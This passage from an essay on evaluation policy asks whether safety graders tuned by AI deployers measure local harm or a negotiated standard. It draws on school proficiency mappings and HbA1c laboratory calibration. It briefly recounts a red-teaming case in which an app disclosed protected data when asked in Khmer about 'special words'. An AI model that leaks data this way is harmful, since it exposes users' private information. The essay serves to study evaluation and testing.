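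Differences like these put pressure on jurisdictions that keep stricter rules. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) says that other major jurisdictions' delays and deviations from the agreed standards have increased concern about EU banks' ability to compete. A similar floor for AI graders would first require a standard grader from which to calculate it. Deployers whose rivals were exempt would probably raise the same concern about competition.

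### What "proficient" means from state to state

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 and its 2015 successor require every American state to define and report its own standards in reading and mathematics. Each state chooses its test and its cut score, the lowest score that counts as proficient. If 70% of children are proficient in one state and 50% in another, the first may have better schools or just a lower cut score.

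Samples of pupils in every state also take a national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which reports scores from 0 to 500. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, uses NAEP to put the states' cut scores on one scale. It can do this because Congress requires the states to take part, according to its technical notes (NCES, 2026).

Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, describe the method with an example. Suppose that 70% of a state's pupils meet its standard for proficiency. NCES finds the NAEP score that 70% of that state's pupils reach or exceed. If the score is 241, then 241 is the NAEP equivalent of the state's cut score. In other words, the equivalent score c satisfies

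share of the state's pupils with a NAEP score of at least c = share whom the state calls proficient

If a neighbouring state also reports 70%, but the top 70% of its pupils start at a NAEP score of 205, its standard is 36 points lower than the first state's.

The latest full edition came out in February 2026 and covers tests from the 2021–22 school year. The table shows the gap in NAEP points between the highest and lowest state standards, among states with data for all three years. For comparison, the last column shows the gap between NAEP's own Basic and Proficient levels.

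| | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 | NAEP Basic to Proficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 76 | 38 | 49 | 30 |
| Grade 4 mathematics | 49 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| Grade 8 reading | 65 | 52 | 49 | 38 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 53 | 45 | 52 | 37 |

In fourth-grade reading, the strictest and most lenient state standards were 49 points apart, more than the 30 points between Basic and Proficient. Standards in Iowa and Virginia fell below Basic, while those in Massachusetts and five other states reached Proficient. A child with the same reading ability could therefore be rated proficient in one state and fall well short in another.

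The spread has narrowed since 2013 in every test except eighth-grade mathematics, where the small change isn't statistically significant. The lowest standards also rose. In 2013, 26 of 48 states had a fourth-grade reading standard below NAEP Basic, and by 2019 only one did. But the spread grew again between 2019 and 2022 in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics. Yee and Cramer measure these changes but don't explain them, so we can't tell from their report whether publishing the comparison made states stricter.

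The only 2024 results so far, NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*, place three states below Basic in fourth-grade reading, 46 at Basic and two at Proficient. They give levels without the underlying scores, so they do not show whether the spread changed. They also use a shortened method, and in the previous round, results for 11 states changed between the preliminary and final versions. The fuller report is due later in 2026.

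### A record year in Oklahoma

In 2024 Oklahoma reported that the share of its fourth-graders proficient in reading had risen by 24 percentage points in two years. FutureEd's *The new NAEP scores highlight a standards gap in many states* explains that the state had lowered its proficiency standards and that officials did not mention this when they released the scores. State records obtained by a local news organisation showed that results would otherwise have been the same as in 2023 or slightly lower. The change reversed a tougher standard that Oklahoma had adopted in 2017 to move closer to NAEP, according to a local report headed *State's Academic Progress Stagnant*.

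The mapping also shows a drop in Oklahoma's standards for fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, from the Proficient level in 2022 to Basic in the preliminary results for 2024. Some of that drop could come from the shortened method. The full report gives a state the higher level if its margin of error reaches the boundary, but the preliminary results may not apply this rule.

Oklahoma may have had decent reasons for an easier standard, but a parent who saw a 24-point rise would naturally have thought children were reading better. A company that loosens its grader between two versions of a chatbot could produce the same kind of rise in scores, and its customers would have no national test to compare those scores with.

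The NCES scale has limits too. Ten states used the same Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium test and standard in 2022, but separate estimates for such states can still differ because of sampling, teaching and differences between the tests. Small differences on the scale therefore don't prove that two standards are different. Yee and Cramer also had to leave 12 states out of eighth-grade mathematics, most of them because many pupils had taken a test in algebra or another advanced course instead. If two deployers' graders look for different harms, a common scale will have similar omissions.

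### Errors and choices

A default is a definite event that the lender's contract defines in advance, so Behn and colleagues could show which of two differing estimates was too low. Deployers A and B have no equivalent event to resolve their disagreement about 40 painkiller replies. Some harms leave evidence, such as complaints, lawsuits and hospital admissions, but someone who takes too many tablets on a chatbot's advice may never tell the company. And no later event will settle whether a reply was offensive. The German banks understated risk for years even though supervisors had defaults to check against, so a lenient grader could presumably stay in use even longer.

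A safety label can also depend on a choice about how much harm to tolerate, whereas a one-year default probability is purely a prediction, so the banks' results do not show that a deployer with a lenient grader has made a mistake. We also can't use them to estimate how large any bias among deployers might be, because banks saved money directly by reporting less risk, while many deployers tune their graders to be stricter and the reward for a pass varies between markets.

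Plosser and Santos's method of looking for bias does carry over. They compared banks' risk estimates for the same loans and checked whether the banks most in need of capital gave the lowest ones, so they did not need to wait for defaults. Researchers could similarly run deployers' graders on the same outputs and check whether the most lenient graders belonged to companies whose systems would otherwise narrowly fail. Sincere differences in values would not obviously produce that pattern. But companies with riskier products might sincerely tolerate more risk, so the researchers would have to compare firms in similar businesses, or follow the same firm as its results moved closer to the pass mark.

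School standards are closer to safety policies, because a state also has to decide how much is enough. A state is not exactly the tested party, since its pupils sit the test, but its officials get credit for the results. Yee and Cramer say that their mapping doesn't make NAEP's levels more valid than a state's, and that states need not copy them. Iowa can keep its standard, and anyone can look up how many points separate it from that of Massachusetts. NCES has to infer that difference from the percentages of pupils who pass each test. The difference between two safety graders would be easier to measure directly, because both can score the same replies.

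## Is a pass from a locally tuned grader a negotiated standard?

A deployer can set its decision line for different reasons, just as a state can with its cut score. The line is local if it reflects facts about harm where people use the system, and negotiated if it reflects what the tested company wanted or could persuade others to accept. Deployer A flags painkiller doses because its users have liver disease, which is a local reason. If A stopped flagging them because its chatbot kept failing, the new line would be negotiated, even if only A's safety and sales teams did the bargaining.

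The notation in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* helps to separate the two:

verdict = g(h(x), s)

Here x is the text under test, h(x) is the grader's estimate of its topic and severity, s is the safety policy, and g applies the policy to that estimate. Local facts can change the estimate. For example, a dose that most adults can take safely is more dangerous to someone with a damaged liver. Bargaining leaves the severity unchanged but alters the policy or how staff apply it.

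*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a local fact. Its test covers six places in Asia and treats a reply as unsafe if it enables harm, danger or a crime in the place concerned. Advice to pack an e-cigarette is therefore unsafe for a trip to Singapore, where importing one is illegal, but unremarkable in most countries. The same rule gives different results because the law differs. The paper scores cultural appropriateness separately. Giving someone a clock, for example, is physically harmless, but in Chinese the phrase for it sounds like one for attending a funeral. The separate score lets manners vary from place to place without changing the safety rule.

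### The argument

The case for calling these passes negotiated has four premises:

1. Whether a system passes depends on the grader's decision line.
2. Tuning on a deployer's labels moves that line towards the deployer's own.
3. The deployer gains from a pass.
4. People who read the assurance claim cannot see the line.

If all four are true, readers learn little from a pass except that the deployer is satisfied with its own system. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because staff who want to launch a product may judge the borderline replies more leniently.

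Weng and colleagues showed how much it can matter where the line is drawn, but the strict and lenient policies they compared were far apart by design. The argument is stronger if sincere people also draw very different lines, because a deployer could then choose a convenient one without anyone finding it odd.

### How much sincere raters disagree

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compares two sets of labels for the same 350 chatbot conversations, one from 104 Americans of varied backgrounds and the other from in-house trust and safety experts. The experts disagreed with the majority of the crowd about 34% of the conversations. Only the experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe, and only the crowd called another 4% unsafe, so switching from the crowd's labels to the experts' would raise the share labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points. The two groups would probably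 disagree less about ordinary conversations, because people had deliberately provoked the chatbot in these.

The company's own staff were much stricter than the public here, which counts against the expectation that insiders will be lenient. But they were not labelling for a test that a product needed to pass.

More recent work covers more countries. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographical background of their raters. They sorted countries into four groups by the values people expressed in a worldwide survey. In most of the datasets they could analyse this way, about 10% of the items would probably have been called unsafe by raters from exactly one group. For example, none of eight raters from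 one group considered a comment attacking the Catholic Church harmful, but all five from another group did. The 10% figure is rough, because it falls to about 3% under a stricter threshold and a group needed only three raters to count.

Culture explained little of the disagreement. Adding a rater's cultural region to the statistical model reduced the variation between raters by only about 5% on average, and adding demographic details such as age and gender had a similar effect. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) also found little effect of raters' traits in *PluriHarms*, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Those traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. A deployer that says its labels reflect local culture may therefore have recorded mainly the personal views of the three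 people it hired.

Li and colleagues also found that people disagreed most about prompts of medium to high severity. One prompt that divided them was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A system that rarely produces output in that severity range would get much the same result from any reasonable grader.

Singapore's regional exercises show that a difference between labellers can easily look like a difference between systems. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (Infocomm Media Development Authority [IMDA], 2025) describes an event at which 54 experts from nine countries tried to get stereotyped replies out of four language models. Malaysia's experts put religion among their top three concerns, Vietnam's put geography, and India's added caste. Annotators accepted 67.2% of the flagged replies in regional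 languages as biased, compared with 49.2% of those in English.

IMDA suggests that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that other factors may have affected the figures. One could be a difference in strictness between annotators. At the event, people affiliated with IMDA scored the English replies, while each country's own annotator scored the replies in the regional language. If the national annotators were stricter, that would account for part of the gap.

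Parrish and colleagues' Korean results have a similar problem. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was above 0.9 for English prompts but only about 0.5 for Korean ones. However, hired annotators rated the English prompts and nine of the paper's co-authors rated the Korean ones, so it is hard to tell whether the language or the choice of raters caused the gap.

### Objections to the premises

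The best argument for letting a pass depend on where the line is drawn is that some harms vary with the setting. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a language model scored health and financial advice from three chatbots, first for a generic user and then for users with detailed profiles. The same advice scored about 5 out of 7, or "safe", for the generic user but 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable ones. The researchers did not validate the scores against human ratings on a large scale, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but scores fell for all three chatbots and in both subjects.

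This objection succeeds. In that study, knowing more about vulnerable users justified a stricter line, so readers can check whether a deployer's local facts ever justify one too. If those facts favour leniency every time, readers have some reason to suspect that the deployer chose them for that purpose.

A deployer could also argue that an untuned grader already applies another company's policy, so tuning doesn't move it away from a neutral one. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* supports this, concluding that people who intend to apply their own policy may end up applying a frontier laboratory's. An untuned model also can't be relied on to reflect the local public's views. When Saakyan and colleagues asked language models to predict the verdicts of their four cultural groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labeled everything unsafe.

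That is a good reason to allow tuning, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The maker of a general-purpose grader usually has little to gain from one particular helpline passing, whereas the helpline's owner has a lot to gain. (The distinction is weaker when the grader's maker also supplies the model behind the helpline.)

Deployers gain from a pass, but they can also lose by being too lenient. A hospital whose assistant gives a fatal dose could face a lawsuit, and a pass from its own grader might not help much in court. Liability should discourage leniency where injuries are serious and easy to trace, but it will do less about insults, bad advice that people follow privately, or harm to strangers. Even the prospect of a direct financial loss may not be enough, since it did not stop the German banks from understating the risk of their own loans.

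Finally, deployers can show readers what they count as harmful by publishing their labels, or rewritten examples where the originals contain private information. They can also ask outsiders to do the labelling. IMDA recommends consulting people in each country so that the threshold for "harmful" fits their expectations. This is a negotiation in the everyday sense, but the tested companies need not take part.

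Keeping them out can be difficult in a small field. AI Singapore had made one of the four models under test and was also IMDA's partner institute for Singapore. The partner institutes helped choose the experts who did the testing. IMDA sensibly hid the models' names from the testers, and nothing in its report suggests that AI Singapore's dual role affected the results.

The argument therefore works well against a bare claim that a system "passed", because readers cannot tell whether the standard was set locally or negotiated. It gets weaker as the deployer reveals more about its labels. Its conclusion is also a little too strong, because learning that a company is "satisfied with its own system" is still informative. A company that sets its labels honestly will sometimes discover that its system fails them, and a pass at least rules that out.

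### Four hard cases

If a hospital assistant answers questions about drug doses, AILuminate's disclaimer rule would fail a correct dose without a disclaimer and pass a dose ten times too high with one. Both verdicts are wrong for a hospital ward. The hospital can reasonably drop the disclaimer for nurses and pharmacists, who already know to check, but it must still require the dose to be right for the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines.

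The hospital relaxes the line because its users are clinicians, which an outsider can verify by checking who has a login. If the hospital later opened the assistant to patients, the old labels would no longer apply. Patients can't be expected to supply the missing context themselves. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to users' questions, the gap between the scores with and without a profile did not fully close.

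A harm-reduction charity's claim is more controversial. It advises people who already use illegal drugs on how to lower their risk, and an ordinary grader may flag that advice as helping them commit a crime. The charity defends the advice by predicting that these people will take the drugs anyway and will come to less harm if they are well informed. Outsiders can examine the evidence for this, so where the charity draws the line is not just a matter of taste.

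The charity may therefore treat frank, practical advice to people who already use drugs as safe, but not encouragement to start, false reassurance about a dangerous combination, or advice on doses to someone who seems to want to die. Its labels need to distinguish between these replies by severity, because a blanket rule that everything about drugs is safe would also clear a message urging a teenager to try heroin.

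A security firm's coding assistant differs from both because the people most at risk are neither its customers nor its users. The firm breaks into clients' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Its staff may be better than a general-purpose grader at judging whether a piece of attack code is dangerous or has been public for years, so their estimates of severity deserve some weight. They can allow working attack code for a system whose owner has agreed to the test, but they have no standing to accept risks for anyone else. Code that attacks systems outside the agreement, or that spreads by itself, should still count as a violation however the firm labels it.

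The last case is a tutor for children who speak Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Slang, forms of address and ideas about what is rude can vary, and the company will need Khmer speakers to label them. Some local knowledge can be added without changing the safety standard. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, graders judged 194 English prompts containing recent slang or references to recent events. Explaining the unfamiliar terms, with no change to the safety policy, raised the graders' average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, by 0.06. The explanations gave no consistent benefit on prompts in other languages, probably because the graders' training already covered most of the terms.

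A child's protection from harms such as sexual content, encouragement to self-harm and leaks of personal data should not depend on language. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), which reports early observations from a newer exercise with 14 countries, suggests that it often does. One participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get protected data out of an app in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed the data immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. This is a single example, but Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also mentions inadequate multilingual protections among the exercise's main findings. A grader that handles Khmer poorly could also be lenient by accident. Nobody would have negotiated that leniency, and it would not be a local standard either, because it would reflect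 a gap in the grader's training rather than anything about Cambodian children.

### Telling fitting from bargaining

An outsider can't read a deployer's motives but can look at how it made its labels. Four questions seem most useful.

One test is who wrote the labels. Written rules leave labellers a lot of room for judgement, and *Just a strange pic* (2025) cites research in which labellers raised ethical and political concerns that went beyond formal guidelines. Labels from people whose bonuses depend on the launch deserve less trust than labels from clinicians or teachers with no stake in it. But this test can be unfair to small organisations. The hospital's own pharmacists may be the best judges of its doses, and the DICES experts show that insiders can be strict.

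It also matters whether the deployer settled its labels before seeing the results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine experienced developers grading language model outputs. Two first required every entity in a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing many outputs fail, both wanted to require this of only most entities. The researchers call this criteria drift. A similar drift in a safety test would turn failures into passes.

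Drift can be useful, because people often discover what they think by looking at examples. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) questions whether such changes are real refinements or reactions to the particular outputs on the screen. A deployer can keep the refinements and limit the reactions by revising its labels on one set of outputs, freezing them, and then testing the system on new outputs. This would work better if the first set came from several companies' systems with the names removed, so that staff could not tell which verdicts would help their own product. Freezing the labels proves little by itself, since a company that expects poor results can set a lenient standard in advance.

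A stronger safeguard is to let tuning make the grader stricter but never more lenient. An output then counts as unsafe if either the starting grader or the local one flags it:

flagged after tuning = flagged by starting grader ∪ flagged by local grader

The combined set contains everything the starting grader flagged, so the flagged rate cannot fall. Any system that passes after this kind of tuning would also have passed with the starting grader at the same pass mark. Suppose the starting grader flags 25 of 1,000 replies, and local staff want to clear 10 of those and add 3 others. Unrestricted tuning would leave 18 replies flagged (1.8%), so the system would pass a 2% limit. Because the one-way rule keeps the original 25 and adds the 3, it would leave 28 flagged (2.8%), and the system would fail.

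This rule gives readers a guarantee they can understand without seeing the labels, but it also rules out legitimate tuning. The hospital could not remove the disclaimers and the charity could not give its advice, because both need the tuned grader to pass replies that the starting grader flags. The rule suits the security firm and the tutor better if it covers only the harms they may not negotiate, so that everything else can still be tuned.

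The remaining question is whether outsiders can inspect and contest the labels. Labels are hard to read in bulk, but *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* describes a way to summarise them. The method uses a language model to list 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and an embedding model to record which of them appear in each text. It then fits a simple model that predicts a labeller's verdicts from those concepts. This gives a set of rules that the labeller may never have written down, and that can be compared with another labeller's rules. The fitted models predicted the verdicts of language-model labellers with more than 80% accuracy.

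An auditor could use this method to discover, for example, that one company's staff never flag alcohol. It would be less useful for the painkiller replies, because deployer A objects to a missing reminder, and the method detects what is present in a text and deliberately excludes rules about what is missing. Somebody would have to add a concept for the missing reminder, and to do that they would already have to know to look for it. Inspection also achieves little if nobody has to respond to the findings. A patient group that thinks the hospital has mislabelled a reply needs a way to get the label reviewed and, if it is wrong, the test repeated.

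None of these tests is conclusive. A careful hospital could do badly on the test of who wrote the labels, and a cynical company could publish a lenient set of labels that it had frozen months earlier. But a company that does badly on all four tests has given readers no reason to believe that its line reflects local needs.

### If two competitors had to swap graders

Two hypothetical companies, X and Y, sell dose assistants to the same kind of hospital. Each tunes a grader on its own staff's labels and passes with a limit of 2%. A regulator then orders them, without warning, to swap graders and test again. The invented results follow.

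| Flagged rate | X's grader | Y's grader |
|---|---|---|
| X's assistant | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Y's assistant | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Each assistant passes its own grader and fails the other's. If the line each grader draws between pass and fail reflected only local conditions, the graders should have been roughly interchangeable, because the hospitals, drugs and patients are alike. Swapping graders would prove nothing about a homework helper and a tool for crime novelists, because there are good reasons to grade those differently.

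Sincere disagreement could make one grader stricter than the other, so the regulator should look at the home advantage, which is the total amount by which the two rates rise when each company loses its own grader:

home advantage = (3.5 − 1.5) + (3.0 − 1.5) = 3.5 points

If Y's grader were one point stricter on everything, the swap would raise X's rate and lower Y's by one point each, and the home advantage would be zero. A large positive home advantage means each grader is lenient about the particular things its owner's assistant does.

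Bargaining would produce that pattern, but so would two innocent causes. A grader tuned on one assistant's replies may make more mistakes on another's, which people could check by relabelling the disputed replies. The companies might also have built their assistants to follow policies they sincerely hold. If X cares most about drug interactions and Y about doses for children, each assistant will do well on what its maker's grader checks. A hospital presumably cares about both, so the passes would still mean less to it than they appeared to.

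Swapping would work less well as a regular rule. A company that knew its grader would judge only its rival would have a reason to make it too strict. The regulator could toss a coin to decide whether to swap, so that each company had an even chance of facing its own grader. Suppose that a more lenient line raises either assistant's chance of passing by the same amount, and that a company values its own pass at g and its rival's failure at h. Its incentive to be lenient is then proportional to

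½g − ½h

The two motives cancel only if g equals h. In a market with many suppliers, where a pass is only a requirement for entry, a company gains little from one rival's failure, so both companies would still gain from being lenient.

The unannounced swap is still useful because it produces a list of replies that received different verdicts from the graders. For each reply, the regulator could ask both companies to justify their verdicts by naming a fact about the hospitals, the patients or the drugs. Since both companies serve the same kind of hospital, a fact that justifies X's verdict should also apply to Y.

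## Tying local graders to a common reference

Swapping graders shows where two companies disagree, but it doesn't give them a shared scale. Clinical laboratories have built such scales. Their instruments come from competing manufacturers and work on different principles, yet a doctor can usually compare results from different laboratories. HbA1c, the standard blood test for diabetes, is a good example of how this came about, because laboratories once disagreed badly about it and have published their results ever since.

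### One blood sample, 742 laboratories

HbA1c is haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, with glucose attached at one particular place. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous 8 to 12 weeks. Laboratories commonly report it as a percentage, and 6.5% is the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes.

In 1993, 742 laboratories tested the same blood sample in a survey by the College of American Pathologists (CAP), and their results ranged from below 2.5% to above 7.5% (Sacks, Kirkman and Little, 2024, *Point-of-Care HbA1c in Clinical Practice*). The results differed partly because the laboratories were measuring different things. Only about half reported HbA1c, while 29% reported all haemoglobin with glucose attached anywhere and 21% reported an intermediate quantity, HbA1. Two companies that each report a percentage of "unsafe" replies under different policies have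 much the same problem.

This spread is usually measured by the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. *HbA1c method performance* (English and Lenters-Westra) puts the CV between laboratories at more than 20% when the two major trials of diabetes treatment began. If laboratories average 7% for a sample and the CV is 20%, the standard deviation is 1.4 points, so about a third of them would report less than 5.6% or more than 8.4%. A result of 5.6% suggests a low risk of diabetes, while 8.4% is high enough to warrant stronger treatment, according to the limits in Weykamp's review of the test, *HbA1c*.

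The American trial, which ended in 1993, showed that the risk of complications closely follows HbA1c. A laboratory could apply that finding to its own patients only if its 7% meant the same as the trial's 7%. American clinical chemists therefore set up a programme in 1996, now known as NGSP, to align other methods with the trial's. A central laboratory runs the trial's method, and a network of reference laboratories compares its results with the central laboratory's every month. Manufacturers adjust their instruments to agree with the network. To certify a method for a year, a manufacturer has to show that its results on 40 samples agree with a reference laboratory's within strict limits.

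*College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) reports results from the second CAP survey of 2026, in which about 2,500 laboratories tested five blood samples. Between 96.8% and 98.8% of results fell within 6% of the target value. Coefficients of variation were 2.5 to 2.7%, down from 3.9 to 4.2% in the first survey of 2010. Calibration may not account for all of this decline, since instruments also improved and by 2004 practically every American laboratory had switched to reporting HbA1c.

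Results near the 6.5% diagnostic limit still depend on the laboratory. One of the 2026 samples had a target of 6.34%, and the laboratories' results averaged 6.33% with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. If the results were normally distributed, about one laboratory in seven would have reported 6.5% or more. Safety graders are unlikely to do better, so even well-aligned graders will disagree about systems close to a pass mark.

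### From pure chemicals to a patient's result

A result is metrologically traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons connects it to a stated reference. NGSP's chain led back to the trial's method, which other substances in the blood could interfere with. English and Lenters-Westra call this harmonisation, in which methods are brought into agreement with each other or with a chosen method without a defined reference material. Standardisation also requires a precisely characterised substance and a reference method for measuring it.

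The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) published such a method in 2002. Chemists purify HbA1c and haemoglobin without glucose, then mix them in known proportions. They know what each mixture contains without measuring it, so they can use the mixtures to calibrate the reference method. Reference laboratories use that method to measure panels of whole blood, manufacturers calibrate their instruments on the panels, and hospitals use the instruments to test patients.

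The older American scale survived, because the two networks maintain an equation for converting between them:

NGSP result (%) = 0.0915 × IFCC result (mmol/mol) + 2.15

An IFCC result of 48 converts to 6.5% on the NGSP scale. Japan also had its own scale, and from 2010 its diabetes society converted results to NGSP values by adding 0.4 percentage points. A common reference can therefore coexist with local scales, as long as someone has measured how they relate. Deployers who want to keep their own graders could hope for a similar arrangement.

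A reference has no effect until manufacturers calibrate their tests to it. CAP's *2026 ABGIC A Accuracy Based Glucose Insulin and C Peptide* (2026) describes a survey of tests for glucose and C-peptide, a by-product of insulin production. Both substances have certified reference methods. Glucose tests from different manufacturers agreed closely with the reference, but most C-peptide tests still read notably high.

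### Samples that behave like patients' blood

The obvious way to align laboratories is to send them all the same material and have them calibrate to it. Weykamp, Penders and colleagues (1995), in *Standardization of Glycohemoglobin Results and Reference Values in Whole-Blood*, tried this with 103 laboratories using 20 methods. Each laboratory measured two freeze-dried calibrators and two samples of whole blood. Calibration cut the coefficient of variation from 16% to 9% on the sample with the lower value and from 11% to 6% on the other. Two instruments still gave results that deviated.

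Earlier experiments had run into the same difficulty. NGSP's *Background* explains that a "universal calibrator" worked for some methods but not others, because processing can change how a sample behaves in a particular instrument. An instrument may read the processed sample correctly but misread a patient's blood. Metrologists call a material commutable if instruments respond to it as they do to patients' samples. NGSP therefore checks methods on fresh blood and leaves each manufacturer to find calibration materials that suit its instrument.

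Fresh blood is commutable by definition, since it comes from patients, but it deteriorates in the post. Freeze-dried blood keeps well but may not be commutable. In *EurA1c*, 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries tested either fresh or freeze-dried specimens made from the same pools of blood. Laboratories performed about equally well on both, and roughly 95% met the IFCC's criterion. A carefully made artificial sample can therefore be good enough, but someone has to check it against fresh patient samples first. The same question arises for safety graders when an organiser writes test replies by hand instead of collecting them from chatbots.

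### Checking laboratories in ordinary use

NGSP certification shows how a method performs at the manufacturer's site, with one batch of chemicals under the best conditions, while proficiency testing shows how it performs in the laboratories that use it. Three times a year, CAP sends out five blood samples. Each laboratory reports its measurements, then receives the target values and the other laboratories' anonymized results. According to CAP's *2021 hemoglobin a1c results* (2021), the samples come from human whole blood, so a method's bias on them should reliably match its bias on patients' samples. Since January 2025, American surveys have had to use a limit of ±8% around the target, but according to NGSP (2026), CAP-accredited laboratories must still show that they can meet 6%.

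Many users fall outside these checks, because American clinics that run HbA1c tests on simple desktop devices don't have to take part. Sacks and colleagues say there is essentially no objective information about how well the devices perform in those clinics. That may matter a good deal, because a 2017 review they cite found bias in all 13 devices it covered, with average biases ranging from 0.96 points too low to 0.67 points too high. A company that tunes a grader and runs it with no outside check is more like one of these clinics than like an accredited laboratory, even if the grader was excellent when its maker supplied it.

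Laboratories need to check their results against an outside target as well as against each other's, as a recent British failure shows. One HbA1c test had begun to read too high, and a hospital in Luton invited more than 11,000 patients to repeat it. About three-quarters did. *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (PFLM Group, 2026) reports that 45% of the repeat results showed the original to be wrong by more than the method's tolerance. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to a milder condition for 21% of patients, and from that condition to normal for another 21%. Laboratories have reportedly recalled over 55,000 patients.

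Some British laboratories had been judging themselves against the average for laboratories using the same method, instead of against values traceable to the IFCC. If a method drifts, that average drifts with it. Deployers could easily make the same mistake, because many of them start from the same few built-in graders. Ten companies that all tuned the same grader could agree closely even if all of them were too lenient.

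### No pure sample of "unsafe"

Chemists can define, purify and weigh HbA1c, but nobody can purify harm and add it to a chatbot's replies at a known level, such as 3%. The reference for a safety grader therefore has to be a set of labels from people who have first agreed on a policy. This means that graders can be harmonised at best.

That is less discouraging than it sounds, since NGSP also began with harmonisation. Its founders chose the trial's method as an interim reference partly because the equipment was still in place, and they had to settle by convention which form of haemoglobin laboratories should report. The reference was imperfect but good enough to start with, and the chemists improved on it later.

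The trial's method did have one advantage over a panel's labels, because the trial had linked values on that scale to complications of diabetes. Doctors therefore had a reason to care about the numbers, whatever the method's faults. No comparable study links a panel's "unsafe" labels to injuries among chatbot users. If a panel drew the line between safe and unsafe in the wrong place, every grader could still learn to match it.

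Medicine also separates measuring from deciding what to do with the result. Laboratories try to produce the same number for the same blood, and doctors then choose a target for each patient. Sacks and colleagues describe how guidelines moved from a single HbA1c target for most adults to targets that depend on age, other illnesses and the risk of low blood sugar. The same number can also mean different things in different patients. According to Weykamp, an HbA1c of 6.1% suggests a high risk of diabetes in somebody whose red cells are short-lived and a low risk in somebody whose cells last longer.

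Companies could copy this by using a common grader and setting their own pass marks. This would work where deployers agree about what is harmful and differ only in how much of it their users can tolerate. It wouldn't help the hospital whose pharmacists need correct doses without disclaimers, because the hospital wants the disclaimer rule not to apply, and a lower pass mark would only allow more violations of it. So some local graders will remain, and readers will need a way to relate them to a reference.

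### A reference panel for the two deployers

Deployers A and B graded the same 1,000 outputs from one chatbot and reported flagged rates of 5.45% and 1.89%. The rates differed because their staff disagreed about 40 replies that gave a painkiller dose without mentioning the packet. Suppose a reference panel that neither company controls also labels the outputs. It finds 20 of the 40 unsafe, perhaps because those users had mentioned drinking or taking other medicines. With the ten clearly harmful outputs, that makes 30 unsafe and 970 safe.

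The labelled outputs form an anchor set for comparing both graders against the same labels. A's grader learned to treat all 40 borderline replies as unsafe, so it flags 90% of them regardless of the panel's labels. B's grader learned to treat them as safe and flags 1%.

| | A's grader | B's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the panel's 30 unsafe outputs | 27 | 9.2 |
| Flagged, of the panel's 970 safe outputs | 27.5 | 9.7 |
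| Sensitivity against the panel | 0.90 | 0.307 |
| Specificity against the panel | 0.972 | 0.990 |
| Flagged rate | 5.45% | 1.89% |
| Corrected rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Result with a 2% pass mark | Fail | Fail |

(The counts are averages, which is why some of them are fractions.) The corrected rates come from the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the panel's error rates in place of each company's own:

A: (0.0545 + 0.972 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.972 − 1) ≈ 0.030

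B: (0.0189 + 0.990 − 1) / (0.307 + 0.990 − 1) ≈ 0.030

With local labels, the same formula gave 5% for A and 1% for B. Now both companies get 3.0%, and B's chatbot no longer passes. A's staff would still say that 5% of the replies are unsafe for people with liver disease, and they may well be right. The corrected figure instead measures how the chatbot does by a standard that both companies' customers can look up.

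The agreement was guaranteed in this case because the panel had read all 1,000 outputs and could have counted 30 directly. An anchor set saves work only when the companies use the same error rates to correct results on new outputs that the panel hasn't read, and the correction can be wrong for those outputs.

### What the correction cannot repair

B's corrected rate is much less certain than A's. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is about 0.297 for B, so it multiplies any sampling error in the flagged rate by about 3.4. For A the multiplier is 1.15. On 1,000 new outputs, B's margin of error would grow from 0.8 points to about 2.8 points, so its corrected rate of 3.0% would have an interval from roughly 0.2% to 5.8%. A's interval would run from 1.4% to 4.6%. Both companies fail on the best estimate, but neither interval rules out a true rate below 2%. To raise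 the lower end of the interval to 2%, A would need about 2,600 outputs and B about 8,100.

Those figures were calculated as if the sensitivities were known exactly. If the anchor set contains 30 unsafe outputs and B's grader flags 9, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 15% to 49%. The corrected rate would be 6.5% at the lower end of that interval and 1.8%, which is a pass, at the upper end. With 300 unsafe anchor items and the same share flagged, the corrected rate would range only from about 2.6% to 3.6%.

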